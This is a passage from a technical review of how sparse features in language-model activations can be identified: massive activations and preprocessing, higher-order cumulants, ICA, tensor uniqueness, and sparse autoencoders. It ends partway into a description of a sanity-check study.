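Real massive activations are more predictable than independent random events because they often occur on the first token of every text. An estimate therefore depends more on how the researcher prepares the data than on chance. For Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component held 88 percent of the variance with 128-token texts, 67 percent with 512-token texts and 33 percent when they joined texts into sequences of 2,049 tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, it held 77 percent with the usual start token and 9 percent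 without it.

A small sample can also miss tokens that matter. In *Coverage-Based Calibration for Post-Training Quantization via Weighted Set Cover over Outlier Channels*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) study coordinates that become very large only on some inputs. If the calibration sample contains none of those inputs, the quantiser sets too narrow a range and cuts off the large values. They therefore chose texts that together activated as many of these coordinates as possible, giving priority to the coordinates likely to cause the most damage. On LLaMA-3-8B, 64 texts chosen this way worked as well as 256 random ones.

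### Remedies and what they discard

Dropping the first token is the simplest remedy, and it loses little if that token is only a start marker. But it works only when the massive activations are on that token. In Delisle and Tan's tests, it reduced the first principal component's share of variance from 96.7 to 3.9 percent in GPT-2, but only from 99.9 to 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-2B, the share fell to 67 percent after dropping the first token and to 15 percent after dropping all special tokens.

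A cutoff on activation length can remove massive tokens wherever they occur. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* excludes tokens whose squared length is more than 20 times the median, which removes at most 0.9 percent of tokens in any of its five models. Such a cutoff is reasonable for analysing ordinary tokens. Training an SAE without massive tokens is riskier, because the SAE then reconstructs them badly and the language model depends on them.

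Delisle and Tan measured this drawback and those of several other remedies. They trained SAEs on preprocessed activations, reversed the preprocessing where necessary, and gave the reconstructions to the language model. The table shows the share of variance outside the first principal component that the SAEs missed, and the language model's loss.

| Preprocessing | GPT-2: variance missed | GPT-2: loss | Qwen-2.5-7B: variance missed | Qwen-2.5-7B: loss |
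|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 4.114 | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| Remove the first principal component, then add it back | 13.4% | 4.116 | 20.2% | 2.465 |
| Centre each activation and scale it to length one | 13.8% | 4.129 | 47.4% | 2.656 |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 4.136 | 19.6% | 2.465 |
| Train without tokens over ten times the median length | 7,687% | 5.320 | 25,329% | 2.866 |

Removing one direction had the best overall results and made important features much more reproducible. In the models where the top 50 features had been less reproducible than the rest, the share of those 50 that reappeared in another training run rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. But the SAE cannot analyse anything else the model represents along the removed direction.

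Scaling every activation to length one gives each token equal weight, so a massive token in a 128-token text accounts for 0.8 percent of the total squared length instead of 99.5 percent. That is still 32 times the average share for one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. Scaling also shrinks differences in feature strength. If the rest of the activation has length 64, feature amplitudes of 100 and 1,000 become 0.84 and 0.998.

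Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Of the corrections Timkey and van Schijndel tried, standardising best aligned cosine similarities with human judgments of word similarity. Replacing values with their ranks also helped in every layer, though often less, and it discards the distances between values.

Standardising works better for outlier dimensions, which are large on many tokens, than for massive activations. The coordinate in the opening example has a standard deviation of about 32, almost entirely because of its massive values. After standardising, a massive value is still about 32 standard deviations from the mean, while the variance on ordinary tokens shrinks from 1 to 0.001. Whitening has the same weakness along directions that are not aligned with single coordinates. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced the error outside the first principal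 component but multiplied the total error by 2.4.

Clipping replaces values beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* clips activations at their 5th and 95th percentiles before measuring correlations between tokens, and a check on Gemma 2 9B without clipping gives nearly the same results. But clipping can hide a rare feature that lies along a single coordinate. If the background is Gaussian with variance 1, these limits reduce an amplitude of 10 to about 1.6. At a firing rate of one in 100,000, the feature's contribution to the fourth cumulant, which could have revealed it, falls from 0.1 to less than 0.0001. A feature of the same amplitude spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates changes each by only 0.16, so clipping barely affects it.

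Robust covariance estimators limit the influence of any small group of tokens. The minimum covariance determinant method looks for the subset of tokens, of a chosen size, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and ignores the rest. Tyler's estimator keeps every token but gives less weight to those far from the centre. Both can resist massive activations, but they can also discount the tokens on which a rare feature fires, because those are a small group too.

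Trimming the most distant tokens can also remove tokens on which a rare feature fires, and the share removed depends on the feature's amplitude. In a Gaussian background with 4,096 dimensions and variance 1 in each, the squared distance from the centre has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 91. A feature with amplitude 10 adds about 100, so discarding the most distant 10 percent of all tokens would remove about 43 percent of the tokens on which it fires. A feature with amplitude 30 adds about 900, and discarding even 1 percent of all tokens would remove nearly all of those on which it fires. A much looser limit, such as ten times the median length, would keep them. Examining the discarded tokens separately also helps, because sink tokens point in nearly the same direction as each other, and a token with a strong rare feature usually does not share that direction.

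## Higher-order statistics that can identify sparse features

Sparse features are non-Gaussian, and their higher cumulants capture how they differ from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. These cumulants can determine feature directions that the covariance cannot, even when there are more features than dimensions. However, they usually take more data to estimate than the covariance, and they are more sensitive to outliers.

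### What the third and fourth cumulants add

The cumulants of a variable $y$ are the coefficients $\kappa_1, \kappa_2, \dots$ in the expansion

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{ty}\big] = \kappa_1 t + \kappa_2 \frac{t^2}{2} + \kappa_3 \frac{t^3}{6} + \kappa_4 \frac{t^4}{24} + \cdots$$

The first cumulant of a random variable $y$ is its mean, the second is its variance, and the third is $\mathbb{E}[(y-\mathbb{E}y)^3]$. Dividing the third by the cube of the standard deviation gives the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a Gaussian, the cumulant generating function $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{ty}]$ equals $\mu t + \sigma^2 t^2/2$, so every cumulant from the third on is zero. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves the converse, that a variable is Gaussian if every cumulant from the third on is zero.

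We can conclude much less from a single zero cumulant. The table shows the skewness and excess kurtosis of one feature that is either off or on at a constant amplitude.

| Firing rate | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.211 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 0.01 | 9.8 | 95 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 995 |

A two-valued feature that fires on 21.1 percent of tokens has the same excess kurtosis as a Gaussian. When such a feature fires on only a small fraction $p$ of tokens, its skewness is close to $1/\sqrt{p}$ and its excess kurtosis is close to $1/p$, so both are large.

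### The three features at 120 degrees

For independent features, the cumulant of order $k$ along a direction $u$ is the sum of the features' cumulants of order $k$, each multiplied by $(u^\top d_i)^k$. Let $\theta$ be the angle between $u$ and the first of the three evenly spaced features. The cubes of the three inner products $u^\top d_i$ sum to $\tfrac34\cos 3\theta$, and their fourth powers sum to $\tfrac98$ for every $\theta$.

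With a firing rate of 0.01 and amplitude 1, the skewness is $4.02\cos 3\theta$. It reaches 4.02 along each feature, falls to zero 30 degrees away and reaches −4.02 opposite each feature. The excess kurtosis is 47.5 in every direction, so it shows that the cloud is far from Gaussian but not where the features are.

Which statistic can identify the features depends on how they are arranged. Elhage and colleagues' small network stored four features as two opposite pairs. If the features are equally frequent and strong, the skewness is zero in every direction, and the excess kurtosis is twice as large along the features as halfway between adjacent ones. For their pentagon of five features, the skewness is also zero and the excess kurtosis is the same in every direction, so the fifth cumulant is the first that varies with direction.

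Even a statistic that peaks at the features may not determine them. Suppose one feature points at 0 degrees, with firing rate 0.029 and amplitude 0.68, and two others point at 110 and 250 degrees, each with firing rate 0.004 and amplitude 1.44. These three have the same covariance as the evenly spaced features and the same skewness in every direction. (Their mean lies 0.016 from the origin, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.12.) The fourth cumulants rule this alternative out, because only evenly spaced triples have a fourth cumulant that is the same in every direction. Rotating an evenly spaced triple doesn't change its fourth cumulants, but the third cumulants fix the rotation. If we know there are three features, the third and fourth cumulants together determine their directions, although neither does so alone.

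### Independent component analysis

The classical result applies when there are no more features than dimensions. Comon proved in 1994 that if $m$ independent, non-constant sources pass through an invertible $m \times m$ mixing matrix, the distribution of the mixtures determines the matrix, up to the order and scale of its columns, exactly when at most one source is Gaussian. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, trace this to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian.

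The second theorem implies the first. Suppose two different sets of sources explain the same data. Each source in the second set is then a weighted sum of sources in the first. The sources in the second set are independent, so a non-Gaussian source from the first set can appear in only one of them. If no source is Gaussian, each new source must therefore be an old one, possibly rescaled. A single Gaussian source cannot appear in several new sources either, because they would then be correlated. The argument fails with two Gaussian sources, because a rotation of that pair cannot be detected from the data.

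Forré proves that the sources remain identifiable when the activations contain Gaussian noise of any covariance, if the feature directions are linearly independent and no source is the sum of a Gaussian variable and an independent variable. A feature that is exactly zero on some tokens always meets the second condition, because a sum with an independent Gaussian variable has zero probability of equaling any particular value.

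FastICA is a standard algorithm for finding the sources. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the mean and whiten the activations, which makes the feature directions orthogonal and leaves only a rotation unknown.
2. Start from a random unit vector $w$ and replace it with
$$w \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\big[z\,(w^\top z)^3\big] - 3w,$$
where $z$ is the whitened activation. Rescale $w$ to length one, and repeat until it stops changing, apart from its sign.
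3. Search for the next direction in the same way, but only among vectors at right angles to those already found.

Each update replaces $v_i$, the component of $w$ along source $i$, with $v_i^3$ times that source's excess kurtosis. The algorithm therefore settles on a single source very quickly. With two sources of equal kurtosis, components of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.92 and 0.39 after rescaling, then 0.997 and 0.075, then 1.000 and 0.0004. Forré proves that the directions with the largest absolute excess kurtosis are exactly those of the most strongly non-Gaussian sources. If every source has zero excess kurtosis, the criterion provides no information, even if the sources are not Gaussian. Users often replace the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly, which makes the search less sensitive to outliers.

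FastICA returns at most $m$ directions because its third step keeps them at right angles, and under superposition whitening cannot make all the features orthogonal. For the three features in a plane, the covariance is already the same in every direction, so whitening only rescales the data. The excess kurtosis is also the same in every direction, so the update leaves every starting direction unchanged. A version that maximised skewness would find one feature correctly, but its second direction would have to be at 90 degrees to the first, which is 30 degrees away from the nearest line through a feature.

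### Tensors and more features than dimensions

The limit of $m$ directions belongs to the algorithm, and the statistics themselves can determine many more. Just as the covariances form a matrix with two indices, the third cumulants form an array with three indices and the fourth cumulants an array with four. Such arrays are called tensors. For independent features, the tensor of order $k$ is

$$T_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa_k(f_i)\; d_i \otimes d_i \otimes \cdots \otimes d_i ,$$

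with $k$ copies of each direction. For $k=2$ this is the covariance formula, where many different dictionaries give the same sum. For $k \geq 3$, the sum usually has only one decomposition if there are not too many features.

A short calculation shows why a third index helps when the directions are linearly independent and $n = m$. Multiplying $T_3$ by a vector $v$ along one index leaves an ordinary matrix, $D\Lambda_v D^\top$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $\Lambda_v$ is diagonal with entries $\kappa_3(f_i)\,(v^\top d_i)$. Doing the same with another vector $w$ gives a second matrix, and

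$$\big(D\Lambda_v D^\top\big)\big(D\Lambda_w D^\top\big)^{-1} = D\,\Lambda_v\Lambda_w^{-1} D^{-1} .$$

The eigenvectors of this product are the feature directions, and they need not be orthogonal. For almost any choice of $v$ and $w$, the eigenvalues are all different, so there is no rotational ambiguity.

Kruskal's theorem, from the 1970s, extends uniqueness to more features than dimensions. It uses the Kruskal rank of the directions, which is the largest number $r$ such that every set of $r$ of them is linearly independent. Directions in general position in $m$ dimensions have Kruskal rank $m$. In the form given by *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (2025), the decomposition of an order-$k$ cumulant tensor is unique if

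$$2n + k - 1 \le k\,r .$$

*Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) notes that this allows up to $1.5m - 1$ features in $m$ dimensions for third cumulants. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 6,143 features, and the fourth-order version allows 8,190. The theorem requires the features to have nonzero cumulants of the chosen order, but they don't have to be sparse.

A proof in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) also multiplies the tensor by a vector $v$. Suppose a second dictionary gives the same tensor. If $v$ is perpendicular to many of the second dictionary's directions, their terms vanish and the remaining terms add up to a matrix of low rank. Both dictionaries give the same matrix, so the first dictionary's terms must also add up to a matrix of low rank. Kruskal's condition ensures that this happens only if $v$ is perpendicular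 to enough of the first dictionary's directions too. Applying this to many choices of $v$ shows that the two lists of directions match.

The three features in a plane have Kruskal rank 2. They fail Kruskal's condition at third order, where it requires $8 \le 6$, and at fourth order, where it requires $9 \le 8$, but satisfy it at fifth order, where it requires $10 \le 10$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) points out, and in this example the third and fourth cumulants together are already enough to identify the features.

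For directions without special symmetry, the true limit is much higher. Wang and Seigal prove that in $m$ dimensions, the second and fourth cumulants determine generic directions for up to $m(m-1)/2$ independent sources, if one source is Gaussian and the others have nonzero fourth cumulants. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 8.4 million sources. If no source is Gaussian, the full distribution determines the directions for any number of sources, provided that no two lie on the same line. Opposite pairs of features, like those in Elhage and colleagues' network, violate this condition. The data contain only the difference between the two features' strengths, so the distribution is the same whether that difference comes from two opposite features or from one feature that can be positive or negative.

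All these tensor results assume that features are independent. If "is written in French" tends to occur with another feature, the cumulant tensor contains extra terms that mix the two directions, and decomposing it may not recover either one. The fourth-cumulant tensor is also too large to compute in full in practice for a large language model, since it has about 12 trillion distinct entries for 4,096 dimensions.

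### Uniqueness from sparsity alone

A different line of work assumes sparsity instead of independence. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider data in which each sample combines at most $k$ of $n$ features. They require that no two different combinations of $k$ features produce the same sample. This means that every set of $2k$ feature directions must be linearly independent, so $2k$ cannot exceed the dimension $m$ of the data. Under this condition, they prove that, given enough samples, any dictionary of the same size that explains every sample with at most $k$ features must be the original one, up to the order, sign and scale of its features.

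The proof starts from the subspaces spanned by groups of $k$ features. The alternative dictionary has only finitely many such groups, so if the data contain enough samples from one original group, at least $k$ of those samples must use the same alternative group. The two groups then span the same $k$-dimensional subspace. Two groups that differ in one feature span subspaces that intersect in $k-1$ dimensions, so the alternative dictionary must match those smaller subspaces too. Repeating this step reduces the subspaces to single lines, which are the feature directions.

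When each sample has one active feature, the argument needs only one sample from each feature. The plane with three features nearly fits this case, because 99 percent of the tokens with any active feature have exactly one. The number of samples the argument uses grows very fast as more features are active at once. Hillar and Sommer's random construction uses $k+1$ samples from every possible group of $k$ features. For 100,000 features, that is about 15 billion samples if two features are active at a time, and about $10^{344}$ if 100 are. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeed with less data.

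Without superposition, the requirements are much weaker. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites several studies showing that an efficient algorithm can find a dictionary of $n$ features from roughly $n\log n$ samples when at most on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ features are active at a time. For 4,096 features, this suggests about 64 active at a time and 34,000 samples, up to constant factors.

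Once the directions are known, sparsity also helps to recover the strengths. Wang and Seigal note that inverting the mixing matrix no longer recovers the sources when there are more sources than dimensions. But Shi and colleagues describe results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If the directions are sufficiently spread out, sparse optimisation recovers $k$ active features out of $n$ exactly from a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$. For 100 active features out of 100,000, $k\log(n/k)$ is about 690, well below 4,096, although the number of dimensions needed also depends on the constant factor.

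### How superposition weakens the signal

In superposition, the nearly Gaussian interference from the other features masks much of a rare feature's own departure from a Gaussian. For $n$ features with random directions in $m$ dimensions, all with firing rate $p$ and amplitude 1, the excess kurtosis along one of the features is approximately

$$\frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{1 + 3n/m^2}{(1 + n/m)^2} .$$

In the numerator, the 1 comes from the feature itself and $3n/m^2$ from the others.

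Suppose 3,200 features share 100 dimensions and each has a firing rate of 0.00625, so that 20 are active on an average token. A feature measured without interference would have an excess kurtosis of about 160. In superposition, the excess kurtosis along its direction is about 0.29, compared with 0.15 along a random direction. A researcher who already knew the direction could detect this difference with about 4,400 tokens. A researcher who didn't know it would have to find it among many others that look nearly as non-Gaussian.

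More dimensions make features considerably easier to identify. In the earlier example with 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the excess kurtosis is about 1.6 along a feature and 0.03 along a random direction. By the formula, a feature contributes more to the fourth cumulant along its direction than all the others combined only if $n$ is below about $m^2/3$. The first example, with 100 dimensions, is close to its limit of about 3,333 features. The limit for 4,096 dimensions is about 5.6 million.

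### The price in data

Kurtosis averages fourth powers, so it can depend mostly on a few tokens with extreme values. If one of a million Gaussian values with variance 1 is replaced by 100, the variance rises only to 1.01, but the excess kurtosis rises from 0 to about 98. A search for the least Gaussian directions in a language model would therefore tend to find massive activations first, unless the researcher removes them or uses a criterion that grows more slowly than the fourth power.

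Finding an unknown direction also takes much more data than testing a known one. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, measured this difficulty with the spiked cumulant model. It has two classes of inputs with the same mean and covariance. One class is Gaussian. The other is Gaussian in every direction except one, the spike, along which the value is

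$$\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}\;g \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;\xi .$$

Here $g$ is a non-Gaussian variable (such as a random choice between $+1$ and $-1$), $\xi$ is Gaussian noise, and $\beta$ controls how far the spike departs from a Gaussian. At $\beta = 10$, the excess kurtosis along the spike is about −1.65. PCA and linear networks cannot distinguish the classes.

Székely and colleagues found three regimes in the limit of many dimensions:

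- If the number of samples grows more slowly than the number of dimensions $m$, no method can reliably distinguish the classes.
- Between $m$ and $m^2$ samples, the data seem to contain enough information, but probably no efficient algorithm can extract it. An exhaustive search over all possible spikes began to succeed at around $m$ samples in small examples, but its running time grows exponentially with $m$.
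- With more than $m^2$ samples, an efficient method exists, based on a fourth-degree polynomial of each input.

For 4,096 dimensions, the gap runs from about 4,000 samples to about 17 million, ignoring constant factors. The claim that no efficient algorithm works inside the gap depends on the low-degree conjecture, under which no efficient algorithm can solve a problem of this kind if low-degree polynomials can't. Székely and colleagues note that the conjecture has no general proof. By contrast, detecting a spike in the covariance takes a number of samples proportional only to $m$.

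They then trained two-layer ReLU networks to distinguish the classes. The networks succeeded once the number of samples grew like $m^2$, matching the predicted limit for efficient methods. Random-feature models, which keep the first layer at its random starting weights and train only the output layer, did no better than guessing. Székely and colleagues explain that with this much data, random features can fit only a quadratic function, while the task requires a fourth-degree one. When the spike was in the covariance instead, random features did learn, but they needed about $m^2$ samples where trained networks needed about $m$. A network must therefore be able to adjust its first layer to find directions that exist only in the higher cumulants.

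Székely and colleagues' calculation also suggests how much data a weaker signal needs. The number of samples $N$ enters through $K^2N/m^2$, where $K$ is the excess kurtosis along the spike, so the necessary $N$ should grow like $m^2/K^2$. The features in 4,096 dimensions with $K \approx 1.6$ would then need several million tokens. The rare feature in the earlier worked example, with $K \approx 0.1$, would need about 1.7 billion, compared with about 4.1 billion for PCA. By this estimate, the fourth cumulant loses most of its advantage over the variance when the direction is unknown. These figures are rough guides at best, because they leave out constant factors and assume a single spike in a Gaussian background.

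Third cumulants might need fewer samples. In the related problem of recovering one direction from a noisy tensor of order $k$ in $m$ dimensions, the best efficient algorithms need about $m^{k/2}$ samples. If the same rule applies here, a direction visible in the third cumulant would need about $m^{1.5}$ samples when the skewness is of order one, or about 260,000 for 4,096 dimensions. Székely and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a symmetric distribution along the spike. Features that are either zero or positive are not symmetric, so their third cumulants are usually nonzero.

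### When sparse autoencoders recover the true features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses the non-Gaussian part of the distribution indirectly, by relying on sparsity rather than computing cumulants. Like the methods above, it assumes that activations are sums of features. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that training a network to classify leads to such sums. When they checked this on images, a network's activation for a picture of an elephant plus its activation for a picture of a pink ball was close to its activation for a picture of both.

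Good reconstruction does not guarantee correct features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an optimal solution for SAEs when the features form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The best SAE then has the true directions but can still get the strengths wrong. In one example, three features point 120 degrees apart. If their true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE outputs 0.3, 0 and 0, because each feature lowers the values for the other two by half its own strength.

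Cui and colleagues prove that full recovery occurs in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every nonzero activation contains a single feature. The solution is also unique if the SAE has as many latents as there are features. In the plane with three features, a firing rate of 0.01 is close to this limit. At a firing rate of 0.5, more than half of the tokens with any active feature have two or three, and the SAE gives wrong strengths on all of those tokens.

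Their theorem also assumes that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. At most $2m$ directions can satisfy this in $m$ dimensions, so the theorem cannot cover 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues propose a reconstruction error that gives less weight to coordinates that mix many features. In their experiments, this weighting made the SAE's latents easier to interpret.

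Chen and colleagues obtained a positive result that allows much heavier superposition. They assume that the feature directions are random and that each token contains the same small number $s$ of active features, all equally strong. Their training method adjusts each latent's bias until it fires at a chosen rate. They prove that, with high probability, every feature ends up with a latent pointing almost exactly along it, after a number of training steps that does not grow with the number of features. Two conditions matter most:

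- The target rate must be at least about the features' firing rate $p$ and, when $s$ is large, at most about the smaller of $\sqrt{p}$ and $mp$. The second limit becomes the stricter one when $m$ is below about $\sqrt{n}$.
- The SAE must be very wide. The required number of latents per feature grows at least as fast as the target rate raised to the power $-s$. With a target rate of 0.01 and three active features per token, this is about a million latents per feature.

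The width condition seems much stricter than necessary. In one test with 128 artificial features in 42 dimensions, half of the samples had three active features and half had 20. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. An SAE with 8,192 latents, or 64 per feature, recovered all the features when its target rates covered a wide range, but 3.9 percent when the rates were badly chosen. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input, recovered 98.4 percent when that number was 20 and 23.4 percent when it was 50.

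The choice of 20 or 50 barely changes what the data contain, so the failures in this test come from the training method. A researcher studying a language model doesn't know the right number and cannot check the recovered directions against the true ones. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis by Tang and colleagues (2026) in which the standard SAE objective has several solutions that fit equally well, some of which merge features or leave latents unused.

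Some of this ambiguity may disappear if the researcher can choose the inputs instead of only observing a sample. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Liu (2026) that an algorithm can recover the directions $v_i$ in a function of the form $\sum_i \sigma_i(v_i^\top x)$ by choosing inputs $x$ and observing noisy outputs. The result holds even when the response functions $\sigma_i$ are unknown and there are more directions than dimensions, under conditions that rule out degenerate cases.

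## Searching language models for non-Gaussian and sparse directions

If a language model's activations are sums of sparse features, a search for non-Gaussian directions should find directions that people can interpret. Independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both find many directions with recognisable meanings. But SAEs also score well on untrained networks and with partly random dictionaries, so a good score is weak evidence that the directions are the network's own features.

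### An early test for sparsity

In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tested whether activations look sparse. They fitted a dictionary to the activations and estimated how many of its entries an average activation needs. When the reconstruction is perfect, their estimate is the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest coefficient. This equals the number of active features if all of them are equally strong.

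On artificial data with 1,024 sparse features in 256 dimensions, the estimate tracked the true level of sparsity up to about 20. It also separated sparse data from three controls, each scaled to have identity covariance. The controls were a Gaussian cloud, data with Gaussian directions but heavy-tailed lengths, and vectors of random plus and minus ones. High kurtosis alone could not have distinguished the sparse data from the control with heavy-tailed lengths.

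Token embeddings from BERT, TinyStories and GPT models were all much sparser than Gaussian data. In four BERT models, every layer was sparse by this measure, especially the first and last. However, Deng and colleagues warn that the method may fail when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because the data then look nearly Gaussian.

### ICA on three language models

ICA returns individual directions that people can inspect. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that early studies applying ICA to language models found no gain in interpretability over SAEs. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) attribute much of this result to standard software that handles language model activations poorly. They fitted an improved version to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million activations from each layer.

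Liu and Han's most important change was to scale every activation to length one before whitening. On raw activations from GPT-2 Small, FastICA's directions converged within the allowed number of updates in only 2 of 12 layers, compared with 8 after scaling. Scaling probably helps by stopping a few very long activations from dominating the covariance. The benefit varied with sample size. With 100,000 activations, 7 layers converged with or without scaling. Liu and Han also accepted a layer if 95 percent of its directions had converged, which raised the count from 8 to 10. In the remaining layers, they searched for fewer directions.

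They then measured excess kurtosis along three kinds of direction in the scaled activations. In all three models, random directions were close to Gaussian, directions from public SAE dictionaries were less so, and ICA directions were the least Gaussian. The near-Gaussian random projections are expected from Diaconis and Freedman's theorem, since scaling gives all activations the same length. The result for SAEs is more informative, because their training does not target kurtosis.

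ICA's lead over SAEs is weaker evidence that it finds better features, because ICA searches for the property being measured. The comparison also used different kinds of direction for the two methods. Liu and Han projected activations onto ICA's directions for measuring a component's strength, which correct for overlap with other components, but onto the SAEs' dictionary directions, which do not.

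The previous section estimated that finding a direction with excess kurtosis $K$ in $m$ dimensions takes roughly $m^2/K^2$ samples. A million activations should therefore be enough to find directions with $K$ above about 0.8 in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, and above about 2.3 in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304. Even with more data, ICA could not return more directions than the activations have dimensions.

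### What the ICA components respond to

Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each model and tried to describe the texts that activated them. Annotators wrote test sentences that should activate a component and similar ones that should not. For example, a component labelled "after" had a score of −22.7 on that word in "The puppy ran after the ball" but only 1.5 on "through" in "The puppy ran through the ball". (The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary.)

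Of the 150 components, 127 received a high-confidence label, 15 a medium- or low-confidence label, and 8 no clear label. A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences and judged 121 to be supported and 6 partly supported. These results are encouraging, but the audit covered only ICA components. Without a similar audit of random or PCA directions, it is hard to know how many of those a determined annotator could also label.

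Most labels described something narrow. Ninety-eight of the components responded mainly to particular words, short phrases or surface forms such as capital letters. To measure this, Liu and Han cut away the earlier text and recorded how many tokens, ending with the current one, a component needed to stay among the 15 strongest. Four components from GPT-2 Small illustrate the pattern:

| Label | Excess kurtosis | Average tokens needed |
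|---|---|---|
| The word "after" | 298 | 1.0 |
| Scientific citations | 33 | 2.0 |
| Video-game language | 31 | 3.2 |
| Repetition of an earlier section header | 23 | 7.7 |

Across all components, the rank correlation between kurtosis and the number of tokens needed was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Firing rate may explain part of this correlation. A feature that is either on or off has an excess kurtosis of 298 if it fires on about one token in 300, and 23 if it fires on about one in 28. A feature that tracks a topic through a long passage is active on many tokens, so its kurtosis is lower than that of a feature for a single uncommon word. Ranking directions by kurtosis therefore favours detectors for particular tokens over features that depend on context.

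### Comparison with PCA and SAEs

Liu and Han also used SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. Its sparse probing test measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept, such as world news, using only the few components that best separate texts about that concept from other texts. Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA consistently did better than PCA and was competitive with public SAEs, even though the SAEs have many more latents.

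The comparison with PCA is the clearest evidence here that higher-order statistics help. After whitening, the ICA components are a rotation of the principal components, so each full set contains the same information. ICA's advantage comes from its choice of rotation, which the covariance does not determine, though scaling the activations may also have contributed.

In a second test, the researchers removed the components most closely associated with one class of text. If the components are good, removing them should damage a classifier for that class without affecting classifiers for other classes. ICA did better than SAEs when the researchers removed a small or medium number of components, but SAEs did as well as ICA, and sometimes better, when they removed more. Liu and Han caution that this test can be sensitive to its settings.

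ICA and SAEs find partly different directions. When Liu and Han compared each audited ICA component with its closest match in a public SAE, the median cosine similarity was 0.42 to 0.44 in each model. The lowest in Gemma was 0.09, about the same as for the closest of 16,384 random directions. Some ICA components also stayed active for longer than SAE latents, which more often peaked on one or two tokens. For example, one financial component in GPT-2 Small rose at "bank" and remained active around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

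### Why SAEs favour frequent features

An SAE computes a list of non-negative strengths $z_j$ from an activation $x$ and uses them to build a reconstruction $\hat x = \sum_j z_j w_j + b$, where the $w_j$ are its dictionary directions. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j\Big].$$

The penalty on the strengths uses information that a covariance matrix lacks. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees, an SAE with the true directions as its dictionary can reconstruct a token with one active feature from a single latent of strength 1. A dictionary rotated by 30 degrees fits the covariance equally well and can still reconstruct the token perfectly, but it uses two latents, with strengths 1.15 and 0.58. This raises the penalty from $\lambda$ to $1.73\lambda$, so training favours the true directions.

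The reconstruction error, however, is an average of squares. Suppose a feature has firing rate $p$ and amplitude $a$, and its direction is orthogonal to the rest of the dictionary. Without a latent for this feature, the SAE's loss includes an error of $pa^2$. With one, the best strength on an active token is $a - \lambda/2$, if this is positive, and the remaining loss on that token is $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. Adding the latent therefore reduces the average loss by

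$$p a^2 - p\Big(\lambda a - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\Big) = p\Big(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

The penalty reduces the effective amplitude, but the benefit remains proportional to $p$. At equal amplitudes, a latent for a feature that fires on a tenth of tokens gives 10,000 times the benefit of one for a feature that fires on one token in 100,000. An SAE with a limited number of latents therefore tends to use them for frequent features. Many newer designs limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their strengths, but they keep the squared reconstruction error.

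A sparsity penalty can also distort features that occur together. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that the best possible dictionary must satisfy. One is that no latent turns on only while another is active. Suppose a network represents a poodle by adding a "poodle" direction to an orthogonal "dog" direction. The penalty would be $2\lambda$ for two latents of strength 1, but $1.41\lambda$ for a single latent along the sum of the two directions. The best dictionary then has one latent for poodles and another for all other dogs, even though the network uses its "dog" direction for both.

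### Recovering known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find the true features when those features are known. They generated activations from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave every SAE the correct number of latents and the correct target for how many should be active.

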